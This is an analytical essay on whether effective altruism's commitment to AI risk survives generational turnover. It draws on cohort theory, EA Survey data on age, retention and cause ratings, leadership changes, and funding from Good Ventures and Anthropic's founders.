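# Generational Turnover in Effective Altruism and AI Safety

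## Cohorts, turnover and the two movements

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It took shape between about 2009 and 2012, mostly among people in their twenties. Since the mid-2010s, a growing share of its money and effort has gone to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control or destroy humanity. The people who brought about this shift are now in their thirties and forties, and many of those who start work on AI risk today have never called themselves effective altruists. If other people replace the ones who turned effective altruism towards AI, do the commitments survive? "Commitments" here means the priority, people and money that a movement gives to AI risk, and its reasons for giving them.

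### Effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruism's ideas are older than its organisations. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who can relieve extreme suffering at small cost to themselves ought to do it, whether for a child drowning in a nearby pond or a stranger dying of poverty abroad. According to *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, arguments like this inspired the philosopher Toby Ord. He calculated that a professor who went on living like a student could, over a lifetime, pay a charity to cure about 42,000 people of blindness, at about £24 each. In November 2009 Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Sixty-four people joined in the first year.

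Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had already founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007, after a group of colleagues in finance looked for good data on charities and often found none. In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism followed as a legal umbrella for the Oxford groups. That same year GiveWell began a partnership with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became one of the movement's major funders.

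Effective altruism's main causes are global health and poverty, farmed animal welfare, existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, such as AI and pandemics) and building the movement itself. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, respondents could choose several causes; 71% supported work on global poverty and 54% supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk". The later turn to AI therefore gave more weight to a concern many members already had. Funding changed more than members' interests did. GiveWell funded only global health and development before 2014, whereas by 2022, according to the EA Forum article, 34.3% of the movement's funding went to existential risk and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

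AI safety is technical and policy work to make sure that advanced AI systems do what people intend and do not cause a catastrophe. The worry behind it began outside effective altruism. During the 2000s a "rationality community" grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and its members were already concerned about AI systems with the wrong aims. The two communities overlapped from the start. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies that danger, attended the first effective altruism summit in 2013 alongside people from GiveWell and an animal charity. In 2014 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* convinced many more effective altruists of the danger, and Open Philanthropy began funding work on existential risk.

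*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) recounts that many effective altruists then went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, drawn both by what AI might do for humanity and by fear of the harm it might cause. By the mid-2020s AI safety had become a field with its own institutions. Fellowships such as MATS train people for research jobs, and AI safety groups have displaced effective altruism groups on some university campuses, so students can now enter the field without any involvement in effective altruism.

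### Generations and cohorts

Karl Mannheim's *The Problem of Generations* (1928) is the classic account of why it matters who a movement's members are, even if the arguments stay the same. Mannheim, a sociologist, imagined a society in which one generation lives forever and no other follows. It would never need to pass on its culture, but its members would have to learn to forget, because they would keep fitting new events into a framework built long ago. In real societies, newcomers do the forgetting. They meet the culture for the first time, from a different distance, and they take up some of it and let the rest go. Mannheim called this "fresh contact". Birth is its most radical source, but a peasant who moves to town also has it, and so, by extension, does anyone who joins a movement.

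For Mannheim, a generation in the full sense consists of people who take part in the same events at an age when those events leave a lasting impression. Young people in Prussia and China around 1800 were the same age but did not form a generation, because they had no common history. Mannheim would not even group peasants in remote districts with the urban youth of their own country, since the upheavals of the day hardly touched them. People's first impressions shape how they interpret later experience, even if they spend their lives rejecting those impressions. Successive generations therefore argue against different opponents. Someone who joined effective altruism in 2010 had to argue with people in a charity sector that often lacked good data on its results, an argument that a student taking up AI safety in 2026 may never have had.

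Mannheim also distinguished memories people acquire through their own experience from those they take over from others, and he thought only knowledge gained through experience really lasts. On that view, an early effective altruist who gave up an earlier priority to focus on AI risk should be more firmly committed to it than a newcomer who received it as settled doctrine. But in the same essay he gives a reason to expect the opposite. What a group deliberately teaches is usually something that has come into dispute, while assumptions nobody questions pass to newcomers unnoticed and become the most deeply held. If concern about AI has become such an assumption, later entrants could hold it more securely than the founders, who had to be argued into it.

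Young people have no fixed political direction either. Mannheim observed that some German student associations of his time were less progressive than the old liberals, and held that the young reorient whatever movement they embrace to suit the situation they find. On this view, we can expect turnover to lead somebody to rework effective altruism's commitments, but we can't tell from turnover alone whether AI will gain or lose as a result. Because Mannheim relied on general psychology and examples from European intellectual history rather than measurements, his essay is a good guide to what to look for but weak evidence that it will happen.

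In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, first published in 1965, the demographer Norman Ryder (1985) used the phrase "demographic metabolism" for the process by which a society outlives its members. Each year's new arrivals may threaten a society's stability, and they also give it the opportunity to change. Ryder (1968) pointed out in an encyclopedia article, *Cohort Analysis*, that new cohorts would be the only source of change if people could not change after childhood. But he thought people could reorient themselves in each of the several social settings they move through in a lifetime, and that some upbringings even encourage flexibility. That qualification matters a great deal for effective altruism, whose members regard readiness to change one's mind as a virtue.

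The encyclopedia article also gives an example of how a snapshot can mislead. In 1939 Wade Frost followed people by cohort and found that the age pattern of tuberculosis deaths had hardly changed, although death records seemed to show that the disease was killing people at older ages. Each cohort had less tuberculosis than the one before it, so in any given year the older people came from worse-hit cohorts, which made it look increasingly like a disease of later life. A survey of a movement can mislead in the same way. If long-standing members favour malaria nets and recent ones favour AI safety, the long-standing members may favour nets because the movement mostly talked about them when they joined, rather than because long membership changed their views.

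### Why year of entry matters more than year of birth

Ryder defines a cohort as a set of people who went through some significant event in the same period. The event is usually birth, but researchers also follow people from marriage, the start of school or a first job. *Cohort Analysis* explains that birth is often used in place of these other events because, if nearly everyone goes through an event at the same age, you can work out from people's ages how long ago it happened to them.

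Cohorts in a movement are best defined by when people joined. Suppose Anna joins effective altruism in 2010 at the age of 20, and Brian joins in the same year at 40. Carla, who was born in the same year as Anna, joins in 2023. Anna and Brian both find a small circle of people who talk about giving away their income. Carla arrives after the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had financed many of the movement's projects, and finds that much of the conversation is about AI. Anna therefore belongs in a cohort with Brian, who found the movement in the same state, even though she is the same age as Carla.

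Sociologists who study activists have come to a similar view. *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements* (Whittier, 1997) draws on the history of a women's movement in Ohio and traces each cohort's sense of who "we" are to conditions inside and outside the movement when its members joined. Wang (2018) studied Chinese feminism after 2000 and described a "political generation" that formed when a shared political awakening drew feminists of different ages together.

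Birth year still matters somewhat. Mannheim held that adults in a new setting adapt consciously but never as thoroughly as adolescents do, so 2010 probably affected Anna more deeply than Brian. Another difficulty remains however cohorts are defined. The present year always equals the year of entry plus the years of membership, so any two of these determine the third. A survey taken in 2026 therefore cannot separate the effect of having joined in 2012 from the effect of fourteen years of membership. More surveys help, but the analyst still needs an assumption from outside the data.

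### Four ways for an average to move

A movement's average view can shift because newcomers think differently from existing members, or because those who leave think differently from those who stay (selective attrition). The combined result of this joining and leaving is cohort replacement. The average can also shift because members who stay change their minds (within-person change), or because an outside event changes everyone's views at about the same time (a period effect).

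A walking club shows how alike these look from outside. The club has ten members, and its organiser asks each of them how far they would like to walk on Sunday. Two want 4 km and eight want 9 km, which makes an average of 8 km. A year later the average is 9 km. Any of the following could have happened:

| Route | What happened | Members | Total km | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers differ | Two people joined who want 14 km | 12 | 108 | 9 |
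| Leavers differ | The two who wanted 4 km left | 8 | 72 | 9 |
| Members change their minds | The two who wanted 4 km came to enjoy longer walks and now want 9 km | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| An event moves everyone | A new bridge opened a better path, and all ten want 1 km more | 10 | 90 | 9 |

An organiser who sees only the averages cannot tell which of these changes happened, and the club's prospects differ a lot between them. If the two long-distance walkers joined, no existing member has changed, and the club now has members who want to walk 4, 9 and 14 km and will probably quarrel. If members left, those who remain agree, but the club has lost a fifth of its people and nobody has changed their mind. If the two reluctant walkers came round, the new average lasts as long as they stay and remain keen. If the bridge caused the change, a flood that destroyed it could undo the change in a week, whoever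 the members are.

The last two rows overlap because an event also changes the minds of people who stay. Survey arithmetic that divides a shift between replacement and change among stayers will count both as change among stayers. A period effect reaches more people than an argument, which persuades only some members. A bridge, for example, changes the choice for every cohort, including people who have yet to join.

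Effective altruism's history shows signs of both. The EA Forum article reports that 22% of respondents to the movement's 2019 survey said they had switched since joining from some other cause to the long-term future or existential risk. That is a lot of within-person change, though the figure leaves out people who had left the movement and does not subtract those who switched the other way. The clearest period effect was a change in career advice. Early members often planned on "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. From about 2015 the central organisations played this down, partly because billionaires such as Moskovitz had committed large sums and skilled people now seemed scarcer than funds. The new advice applied to all members, whenever they had joined.

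Rapid progress in AI looks like a far larger period effect. It makes turnover hard to interpret, because concern about AI could rise in every entry cohort at once. A movement might then seem to have passed on its commitments when its members were mostly responding to the news.

### Goal, reasons and name

Commitments can also survive in part. People's goal (here, lowering the risk from advanced AI), their reasons for pursuing it, and the name they call themselves can each change while the others stay the same.

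Effective altruism got its name after the movement had begun. Members of Giving What We Can had been pledging their income for two years when, in December 2011, seventeen people involved in founding a new umbrella body voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism (MacAskill, 2019, *The Definition of Effective Altruism*). They did not intend the Centre to have a public presence, but the phrase "effective altruism" caught on. By February 2013 the community seemed to have settled on it, according to an update to Kaufman's (2012) blog post *A Name for a Movement?*. The movement kept the name as much of its money moved from malaria towards AI.

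People who work on AI safety may stop calling themselves effective altruists. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Nolan and Forlini describe a series of similar attacks by Trump administration officials who oppose AI regulation. AI safety researchers therefore have an obvious motive to avoid the label, and they can do so without changing their research. So a fall in the number of self-described effective altruists is poor evidence that concern about AI has fallen.

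People's reasons for wanting AI to be safe are harder to observe than names, and they probably matter more. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the future could contain many billions of happy lives if humanity settled space, and his argument influenced many of the effective altruists who put existential risk first. Other people want AI to be safe because they don't want to die. A *Politico* poll that Nolan and Forlini cite found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and few of them can have reached that view through Bostrom's argument. People with these different reasons could work together for years without the difference showing.

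If good evidence appeared that spending on pandemic prevention now did more good than spending on AI safety, effective altruists would, by their own principles, have to consider moving to pandemic work. A researcher who had trained for AI safety and cared about it would have no such rule to follow. A researcher who stayed would share the founders' goal but not their reasons for it, while effective altruists who left would still be acting on those reasons.

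## The founding cohort of effective altruism grows older

The EA Survey is the best record of effective altruism's membership. Members have answered it every year or two since 2014, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, now runs it. In 2024, 2,078 people took part, about 40% fewer than in 2022. The movement's true make-up is unknown, so nobody can check how well the respondents represent it. The organisers suspect that less engaged members are less likely to answer.

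In 2014, respondents had a median age of 25 and a mean age of 27.4. By 2024, the median was 31 and the mean was 32.4. If nobody had joined or left the group, its mean age would have risen by ten years. The respondents' mean age rose by five, so turnover offset about half of the ageing.

Nearly all of that offset dates from 2018 to 2022, when the mean age fell from 31.0 to 30.6. It had risen by 3.6 years in the four years before, and it rose by 1.8 in the two years after, close to the 2 years it would have risen in a closed group. The recent rise is consistent with slower recruitment, which makes a movement age faster. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the movement grew steadily until 2022, when the collapse of FTX badly damaged it. But the movement was also growing before 2018, when the mean age rose quickly, so recruitment can't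 be the whole explanation. There were also far fewer respondents in 2024, so a change in who answered could account for some of the recent rise.

Respondents had a mean age of 32.4 and first got involved at 26.7 on average, about 5.7 years earlier. The average respondent therefore joined in 2018 or 2019, well after the founding period. Newcomers are also getting older, with the average age at joining rising from about 25 in the earlier cohorts to about 28 in recent ones. Part of this gap may be because people who joined early at an older age have stopped answering surveys. Someone who joined in 2010 at 45, for example, would now be past 60.

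Members of the founding cohort who joined at 25 are now between about 36 and 42. The movement as a whole has also matured. In 2024, 57% of survey respondents had full-time jobs and 23% were students, a smaller share than in 2022. The share still deciding on a career strategy fell from 19.6% to 14%, while the share earning to give rose from 10.2% to 15%, as might be expected when more people have salaries.

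### Does the movement neglect older people?

Even so, some members still complain that effective altruism has too few older people. Bar (2025), in *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?*, described a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area where most people seemed to be in their mid-20s and even people in their late 40s were rare. Bar argued that a movement with few older people has less access to political power and money, since the median member of the US House of Representatives is about 58 and baby boomers hold about half of America's wealth. Bar thought the movement also missed out on experience and a wider range of priorities.

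The impression was partly wrong, since attendees who filled in the conference's feedback survey had a mean age of 30. Conferences may also underrepresent older members, because people in senior jobs have less time to attend.

David Moss, who works on the EA Survey, replied to Bar that people overrate the usual explanation, recruitment at universities. University groups and similar outreach bring in only a small minority of members, and most people first hear of effective altruism in ways that are open to any age. Awareness of the movement seems to be highest among people aged 25 to 44, but so few people in the samples had heard of it that the estimates are rough. If older people know less about effective altruism, that may be because they are less interested in it.

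Patrick Gruban, who discovered effective altruism at 40 and was 50 by the time of the exchange, gave more specific evidence on the other side, mostly about hiring. Some organisations look for signs of commitment that are hard to fake, such as volunteering, going to retreats and taking a giving pledge, all of which are much harder for a parent than for a student. Timed work tests reward quick reasoning more than accumulated knowledge, and younger people tend to reason faster. Some experienced professionals told Gruban that an organisation had invited them to apply and then made them start at the first stage, or had hired them and ignored their expertise. Gruban works at Successif, which helps mid-career people move into work on AI risk, and so probably hears more from people who struggled than from those who didn't. Gruban also doubts that effective altruism is the right place for most senior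 people, and more often points them to a donation platform or a book on using one's career for good.

Members of the movement are young largely because the movement itself is new. A student who joined in 2010 is still under 40. That doesn't explain why so few people join at 45. Gruban's account of hiring might, but checking it would require figures on how applicants of different ages fare, and neither side offered any. The answer affects who can succeed the founders. If organisations deter experienced managers, they will have to fill senior posts with people who joined young.

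### What members say about staying

Long-standing members are less satisfied than new ones. In the 2024 survey, respondents who got involved before 2010 gave the community an average of 6.25 out of 10, while those who joined in 2024 gave it 7.55. Newcomers have had little time to be disappointed, however, and very few people were involved before 2010, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the founding cohort dislikes what the movement has become. The early members' scores also varied more, so some of them must be quite content. Older respondents were less satisfied even after the analysts controlled for other differences.

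Veterans do not seem to be planning to leave because of this. 85.9% of respondents thought it likely that they would still be involved in three years, and 4.7% thought it unlikely, with no clear pattern by entry cohort.

Those answers overstate retention because the sample excluded everyone who had already left. Suppose 100 people joined in 2012, 60 have since left, and 36 of the remaining 40 expect to stay. The survey would show 90% of the 2012 cohort expecting to stay, although most of the cohort has already left. To answer the question, respondents also had to assume that the community would still exist in roughly its current form, so their answers don't account for the chance that it collapses.

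People are also bad at predicting their own commitment. For *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), Joey Savoie looked back over five years at acquaintances in the movement and found that about half had become less dedicated. Most of those Savoie talked to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic. The drift had no single cause, but it often came with a life change such as a first job, a move to another city, marriage or children.

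### How many people actually leave

In 2020 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours collected the available estimates of drop-out and added a new one. He counted people as having dropped out if they had stopped both engaging with the community and doing work that it commonly regards as high-impact. The samples are small and differ a lot in how involved people were initially.

| Group | Period | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|
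| 16 of Savoie's acquaintances who gave about half their income, or the equivalent | 5 years | About 2 |
| 17 early staff and volunteers of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 9 years | 3 |
| 69 people on the list for a 2014 weekend retreat | 6 years | About 10 |
| The 24 speakers at that retreat | 6 years | 1 |
| About 1,500 respondents to the 2014 EA Survey | 4 years | About 40% |
| About 27 people whose careers 80,000 Hours thought it had influenced most | About 2 years | None |
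| Members of Giving What We Can | 5 years | About 23% |

For the retreat, Todd and colleagues marked who on the list of names was still involved, using personal knowledge first and then checking doubtful cases against records of engagement. They counted people as involved if they were doing at least as much as keeping the Giving What We Can pledge. The survey figure comes from a cruder method. About 1,500 people answered in 2014, but only 885 respondents in 2018 said they had joined by 2014, so about 40% seemed to have left. This method counts people who just stopped answering surveys as having left the movement, which can be a very large error. About three-quarters of the people who answered in 2022 do not appear among the traceable respondents of 2024, and most of them presumably just skipped the survey.

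In the row on Savoie's acquaintances, the drop-out rate depends heavily on how dropping out is defined. Seven of the 16 no longer gave at their old level after five years, a rate of 44% if any such reduction counts. But Savoie thought that about three-quarters of those seven still gave around a tenth of their income, more than most people ever give.

Todd estimated how many people would leave or become less involved over five years. The estimates were about 10% for the roughly 500 people who were most engaged and had close social ties to the movement, 20% for the most engaged 2,000, and 40% for people who had taken the giving pledge but were not otherwise very involved. Todd also expected losses to slow over time. If the core loses 10% of its members in the first five years, 7% in the next five and 15% over the following twenty, about 71% (0.90 × 0.93 × 0.85) stay for a whole career.

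*Retention in EA*, a later series of forum posts, compared the 20% figure with rates in other movements. It tentatively concluded that effective altruism retains people better than Southern Baptist megachurches or Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Vegetarianism seems to retain people about as well as effective altruism, or slightly better.

Todd's estimates are still the best available, but in 2020, as Todd pointed out, the movement had not yet been through a major scandal. Most members were also under 35, so there was little evidence on whether children and mortgages drive people out. FTX collapsed two years later, and the founding cohort has since reached the age when people often have children and mortgages, so I expect true losses to be higher than Todd's figures.

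### Who runs the organisations now

The members with the closest ties to effective altruism seldom leave the movement, but several have left the jobs through which they shaped it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy, left the funder in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky wrote that the Open Philanthropy job no longer involved much grantmaking and that the Carnegie post would continue the previous year's work on AI risk. Karnofsky moved to Anthropic in January 2025. According to a profile by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Holden Karnofsky*, the work there includes designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary commitments on managing the risks of more capable AI.

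Alexander Berger now runs the funder alone, under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Berger writes in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the rest of the leadership team had been in their roles for less than six months at the start of 2025. Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of the longest-serving staff working on big-picture AI strategy, left during that year. Berger was sad to lose them but glad that people can now also do such work at research organisations such as Forethought and METR.

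The handover could easily have weakened the funder's commitment to AI safety, but Berger's views had moved towards the predecessor's, in large part because of events in AI. Berger had spent most of the previous years on global health and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as colleagues believed. Berger half expected AI progress to slow down each year, but it didn't, and by March 2026 Berger regarded continued fast progress as the default. The funder's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, which the letter attributes to more capable models making experiments more useful.

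Other early organisations have new leaders too. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism and Sjir Hoeijmakers heads Giving What We Can; neither founded the organisation they lead. Robinson told eNCA that AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment but that it would be false to equate AI safety with effective altruism. Neither organisation directs the movement, which has no official leader or spokesperson, so a new chief executive can't change the movement's priorities by decree.

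### Influence through money

A donor can keep far more influence than a former chief executive. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, is still Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner. Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors, so roughly four-fifths of the money depended on two people from the founding period. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the total since 2014 at more than $8 billion.

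Tuna and Moskovitz's newest large commitment is to global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced money that brings the total for GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028, including $2 billion for malaria. The main reason is that Tuna and Moskovitz want to give faster. They also expect other donors to fund the cheapest opportunities soon, which will make saving a life more expensive. The AI boom may also help pay for mosquito nets. *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (Against Malaria Foundation, 2026) reports that the funder has promised the charity future equity from those investments.

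Much larger sums may come from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, were doctoral students when, by Kaplan's account, they spent a car journey discussing which charities could do the most good. They and their five co-founders have now pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. At the offer price of $83 a share, the pledge is worth $112 billion, about fourteen times what Coefficient has directed in its history.

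Early employees' pledges also attract a larger company match. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, and that the company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge but only one for newer staff. A pledge of $1 million in shares therefore generates $4 million for charity if it comes from an early employee and $2 million if it comes from a newer one. *TechCrunch* estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock. A separate company fund held shares worth about $74 billion on 23 November.

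Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their shares and still have a say in the company. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that the seven together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share. Each founder needs to keep only 2% of their original Class A shares to help decide how to cast those votes. A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

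Some of this money may not go to effective altruism, let alone to AI safety. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), a hostile essay, predicts that billions will flow to the movement. But the founders' pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled on recipients and may have to wait up to a year before they can sell their shares. Amodei says he worries that AI will concentrate wealth so much that it breaks society, which could lead him to fund help for displaced workers. Anthropic's first gifts this autumn included $500,000 for a food bank and other charities in the Bay Area. The company has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, so some of its money already goes towards AI safety.

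Wealth tied up in AI companies could also lose its value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and other safety funders are heavily invested in AI. A crash like that would shrink safety budgets even if every founder and member stayed. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies. If Williams is right, the founders' money could keep AI at the top of the agenda while making some responses, such as stopping development, harder to support.

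### Veterans who drop the name

Dario Amodei is the most prominent early figure to have stepped away from the effective altruism label. eNCA describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days who now keeps his distance from it. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, whom the same article calls a leading proponent of effective altruism. Torres considers Amodei's distance from the movement irrelevant and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization".

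Torres has a point, since Amodei still publishes warnings about AI's dangers, has pledged most of a fortune to charity, as many effective altruists would, and has the same political motive as AI safety researchers to avoid the label. But a person can fear AI and give generously without being an effective altruist, which also involves comparing causes to find where a dollar does the most good. Amodei's public reasons for giving are largely about inequality.

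Members have argued for years about whether people who leave the community keep its values. In *The community's conception of value drifting*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one participant accepted that they can, but thought that belonging to the community helps many people keep those values and act on them. The participant cited evidence that more engaged members drop out less, but this could be because the community keeps people committed or because committed people choose to spend more time in it.

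Some founders want to keep the name. Peter Singer, who says he helped launch the movement, defended it in October 2026 after the attacks from Washington. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026), he pointed to the lives that donors save through charities GiveWell recommends, and his argument barely relied on AI. People who learn about effective altruism from Singer will first hear about poverty and how to compare charities. Amodei's audience may learn about AI risk without ever hearing that the two concerns once belonged to the same movement.

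## Did new members or changed minds turn effective altruism towards AI?

In 2015, respondents to the EA Survey rated global poverty far above every other cause. Respondents in 2024 rated AI risk as highly as global poverty. Much of the early shift came from members changing their minds. Many people who answered the survey in both 2015 and 2017 moved towards AI, while recent joiners were less keen on it than veterans were. Some members who disliked the new direction probably left, which would also have raised AI's average rating, but nobody knows by how much. There is less evidence about the rise since 2022, though rapid progress in AI is a plausible cause.

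### The trend in the surveys

Survey respondents rate each cause from 1 (it should get no resources) to 5 (it should be the top priority). In .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, 37% rated poverty the top priority. Research that compares causes came second with 9.4%, so AI risk had at most that share. Two years later, McCormick (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, reported 41% for poverty and 16% for AI. The share of respondents who wanted to give AI work no resources had fallen from about 16% in the earlier surveys to about 6%.

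| Survey | Global poverty | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 37% top priority | At most 9.4% top priority |
| 2017 | 41% top priority | 16% top priority |
| 2018 | 65% top or near-top | Between 31% and 48% top or near-top |
| 2019 | 62% top or near-top | Between 44% and 49% top or near-top |
| 2024 | 30% top priority, about 70% top or near-top | 35% top priority, about 70% top or near-top |

Poverty lost its lead mainly because AI caught up. The share of respondents who rate poverty top or near-top is at least as high as it was in 2018, although its average rating has fallen since 2015. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* gives a median rating of 4 for poverty and 3 for every other cause, including AI. By 2024, both poverty and AI averaged just under 4. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize* notes that AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes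 whose ratings have risen steadily since they first appeared in the survey.

The date at which AI caught up with poverty as a cause depends partly on how the survey organisers worded the question. In 2014 respondents could tick as many causes as they liked. *What Cause(s) Do You Support* (Gaensbauer, 2015) listed 579 ticks for poverty and 332 for AI risks, but we can't compare these counts with later ratings. Later surveys listed AI separately from pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to humanity's future. When the organisers made everyone choose a single broad cause in 2019, 41% chose the long-term future, more than chose poverty, though poverty was still well ahead of AI alone.

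Shifts in the results may also reflect who answered the survey. In the same 2019 survey, climate change received more "top priority" ratings than AI, reversing the previous year's order. Rethink Charity (formerly .impact) could not say whether longtime members had changed their minds, the movement had recruited more people who cared about the climate, or the survey had reached more of them.

### Splitting a change into its parts

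There is a standard piece of arithmetic for dividing a change in an average between entry cohorts. Each cohort has a share of the respondents and an average rating, and both can change from one survey to the next:

**Change in overall average = sum over cohorts of (change in share × average rating) + sum over cohorts of (average share × change in rating)**

A cohort's "average rating" and "average share" are the midpoints between its values in the two surveys. In an invented example, each survey has 100 respondents, who rate AI risk from 1 to 5.

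| Entry cohort | Share, survey 1 | Share, survey 2 | Rating, survey 1 | Rating, survey 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 30% | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Middle | 40% | 30% | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| New | 0% | 40% | None | 4.0 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 3.2 | 3.85 |

The overall average rises by 0.65. To find how much of that comes from changing shares, we multiply each cohort's change in share by its midpoint rating. The early cohort contributes −0.30 × 3.3 = −0.99 and the middle cohort −0.10 × 3.7 = −0.37. The new cohort has no rating in the first survey, so we use 4.0 for both surveys, and it contributes 0.40 × 4.0 = 1.60. Together these come to 0.24.

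The contribution from changing ratings is each cohort's midpoint share multiplied by its change in rating, summed across cohorts. This is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 for the early cohort, 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 for the middle cohort and zero for the new one, for a total of 0.41. Adding the earlier result of 0.24 gives the full 0.65.

A quicker rule of thumb for the contribution of changing shares is to multiply the share of respondents replaced by the difference in average rating between the newcomers and the people they replaced. Here newcomers replaced 40% of the respondents. The cohorts that shrank had an average midpoint rating of 3.4, weighted by how much each shrank. This is 0.6 below the newcomers' rating, so the contribution is again 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24. Replacement therefore changes the average slowly unless turnover is large or newcomers' ratings are very different. If newcomers replace a fifth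 of the members and rate AI half a point higher, the average rises by only 0.1.

The same reasoning applies to location. In 2017, McCormick found that 62.7% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. But only 3.7% of respondents lived in the Bay Area, so their higher rate raised the overall figure by less than one percentage point (0.037 × 18.1). Doubling that share through recruitment would have added less than another point.

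A serious limitation of the formula is that a cohort's average rating can rise without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose that 30 of the 60 early members in the example had always rated AI at 2.4 and the other 30 at 3.6, averaging 3.0. If the 30 sceptics leave, the cohort's average rises to 3.6. If the ten middle members who left had rated AI at 2.3, their departure explains the middle cohort's rise as well. The numbers in the table would be the same, and the formula would still attribute 0.41 to changing ratings, although nobody had changed their mind. Separating selective attrition from within-person change requires following the same individuals over time.

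### Three kinds of time

Even perfect data on every cohort could not fully separate the effects of entry year, years of membership and survey year on people's ratings of AI, because any two of these determine the third.

Suppose all cohorts give AI the same rating in any one survey, and that rating rises by 0.1 a year. Events might have raised everyone's rating by 0.1 a year. Alternatively, each year's recruits might start 0.1 higher than the previous year's, and every member's rating might then rise by 0.1 for each year they stay. In the 2020 survey, someone who joined in 2016 would have gained 0.4 over four years of membership, which would bring them level with a 2020 recruit who started 0.4 higher. Both explanations predict the same rating for every cohort in every survey, so no number of further surveys could show which is correct.

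Following the same people over time doesn't solve this problem. Someone who answers in 2015 and again in 2017 has spent two more years among effective altruists, but also two more years watching AI progress. A comparison with similar people outside the movement would help, since they saw the same events but didn't have the same conversations. Sudden jumps are also easier to interpret than gradual trends. If every cohort's rating jumped between two surveys, an outside event would be the natural explanation. But support for AI as a cause has risen fairly steadily.

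### Members who changed their minds

The best evidence of persuasion comes from Hurford and Barnett's *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* (2017). They matched the 2015 and 2017 answers of 184 people, using encoded email addresses to keep the answers anonymous. For each cause, they counted the people who had started rating it top or near-top and subtracted those who had stopped.

AI gained the most. Of the 184 people, 36 began to rate it a top or near-top priority and 7 stopped, a net gain of 29 people, or 16 percentage points, in two years. Nobody joined or left this group, so the gain can't come from turnover, and it is far too lopsided to be chance. Other far-future causes gained a net 14 people, while politics lost 13. Poverty lost 8, with 17 people moving away from it and 9 towards it, which could easily be chance. It lost more at the very top of the scale, where 35 people stopped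 calling it the top priority and 11 started.

The 184 were a small and probably loyal minority of the 2,352 effective altruists in the 2015 survey. People who take the same survey twice may be more open than others to the movement's changing priorities. The shift might not be the same size among all members, but many people who stayed did come to care more about AI.

New recruits in this period are very unlikely to have caused the turn towards AI. In 2017, about half of those who had discovered effective altruism by 2013 rated AI a top or near-top priority, and later joiners were less likely to do so. As a rule of thumb, recruits like these would have raised average concern about AI only if the people they replaced cared about it even less.

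David Moss, who has compared the cohorts across surveys, found that in 2015 every cohort leaned strongly towards near-term causes, however long its members had been involved. This suggests that early members had not always favoured AI, even though respondents to the 2015 survey had most commonly heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, where people were already worrying about AI. By 2020, people with only a couple of years in the movement were starting to lean towards the long term. The long-standing cohorts had therefore moved too, whether through persuasion or because their more sceptical members had left.

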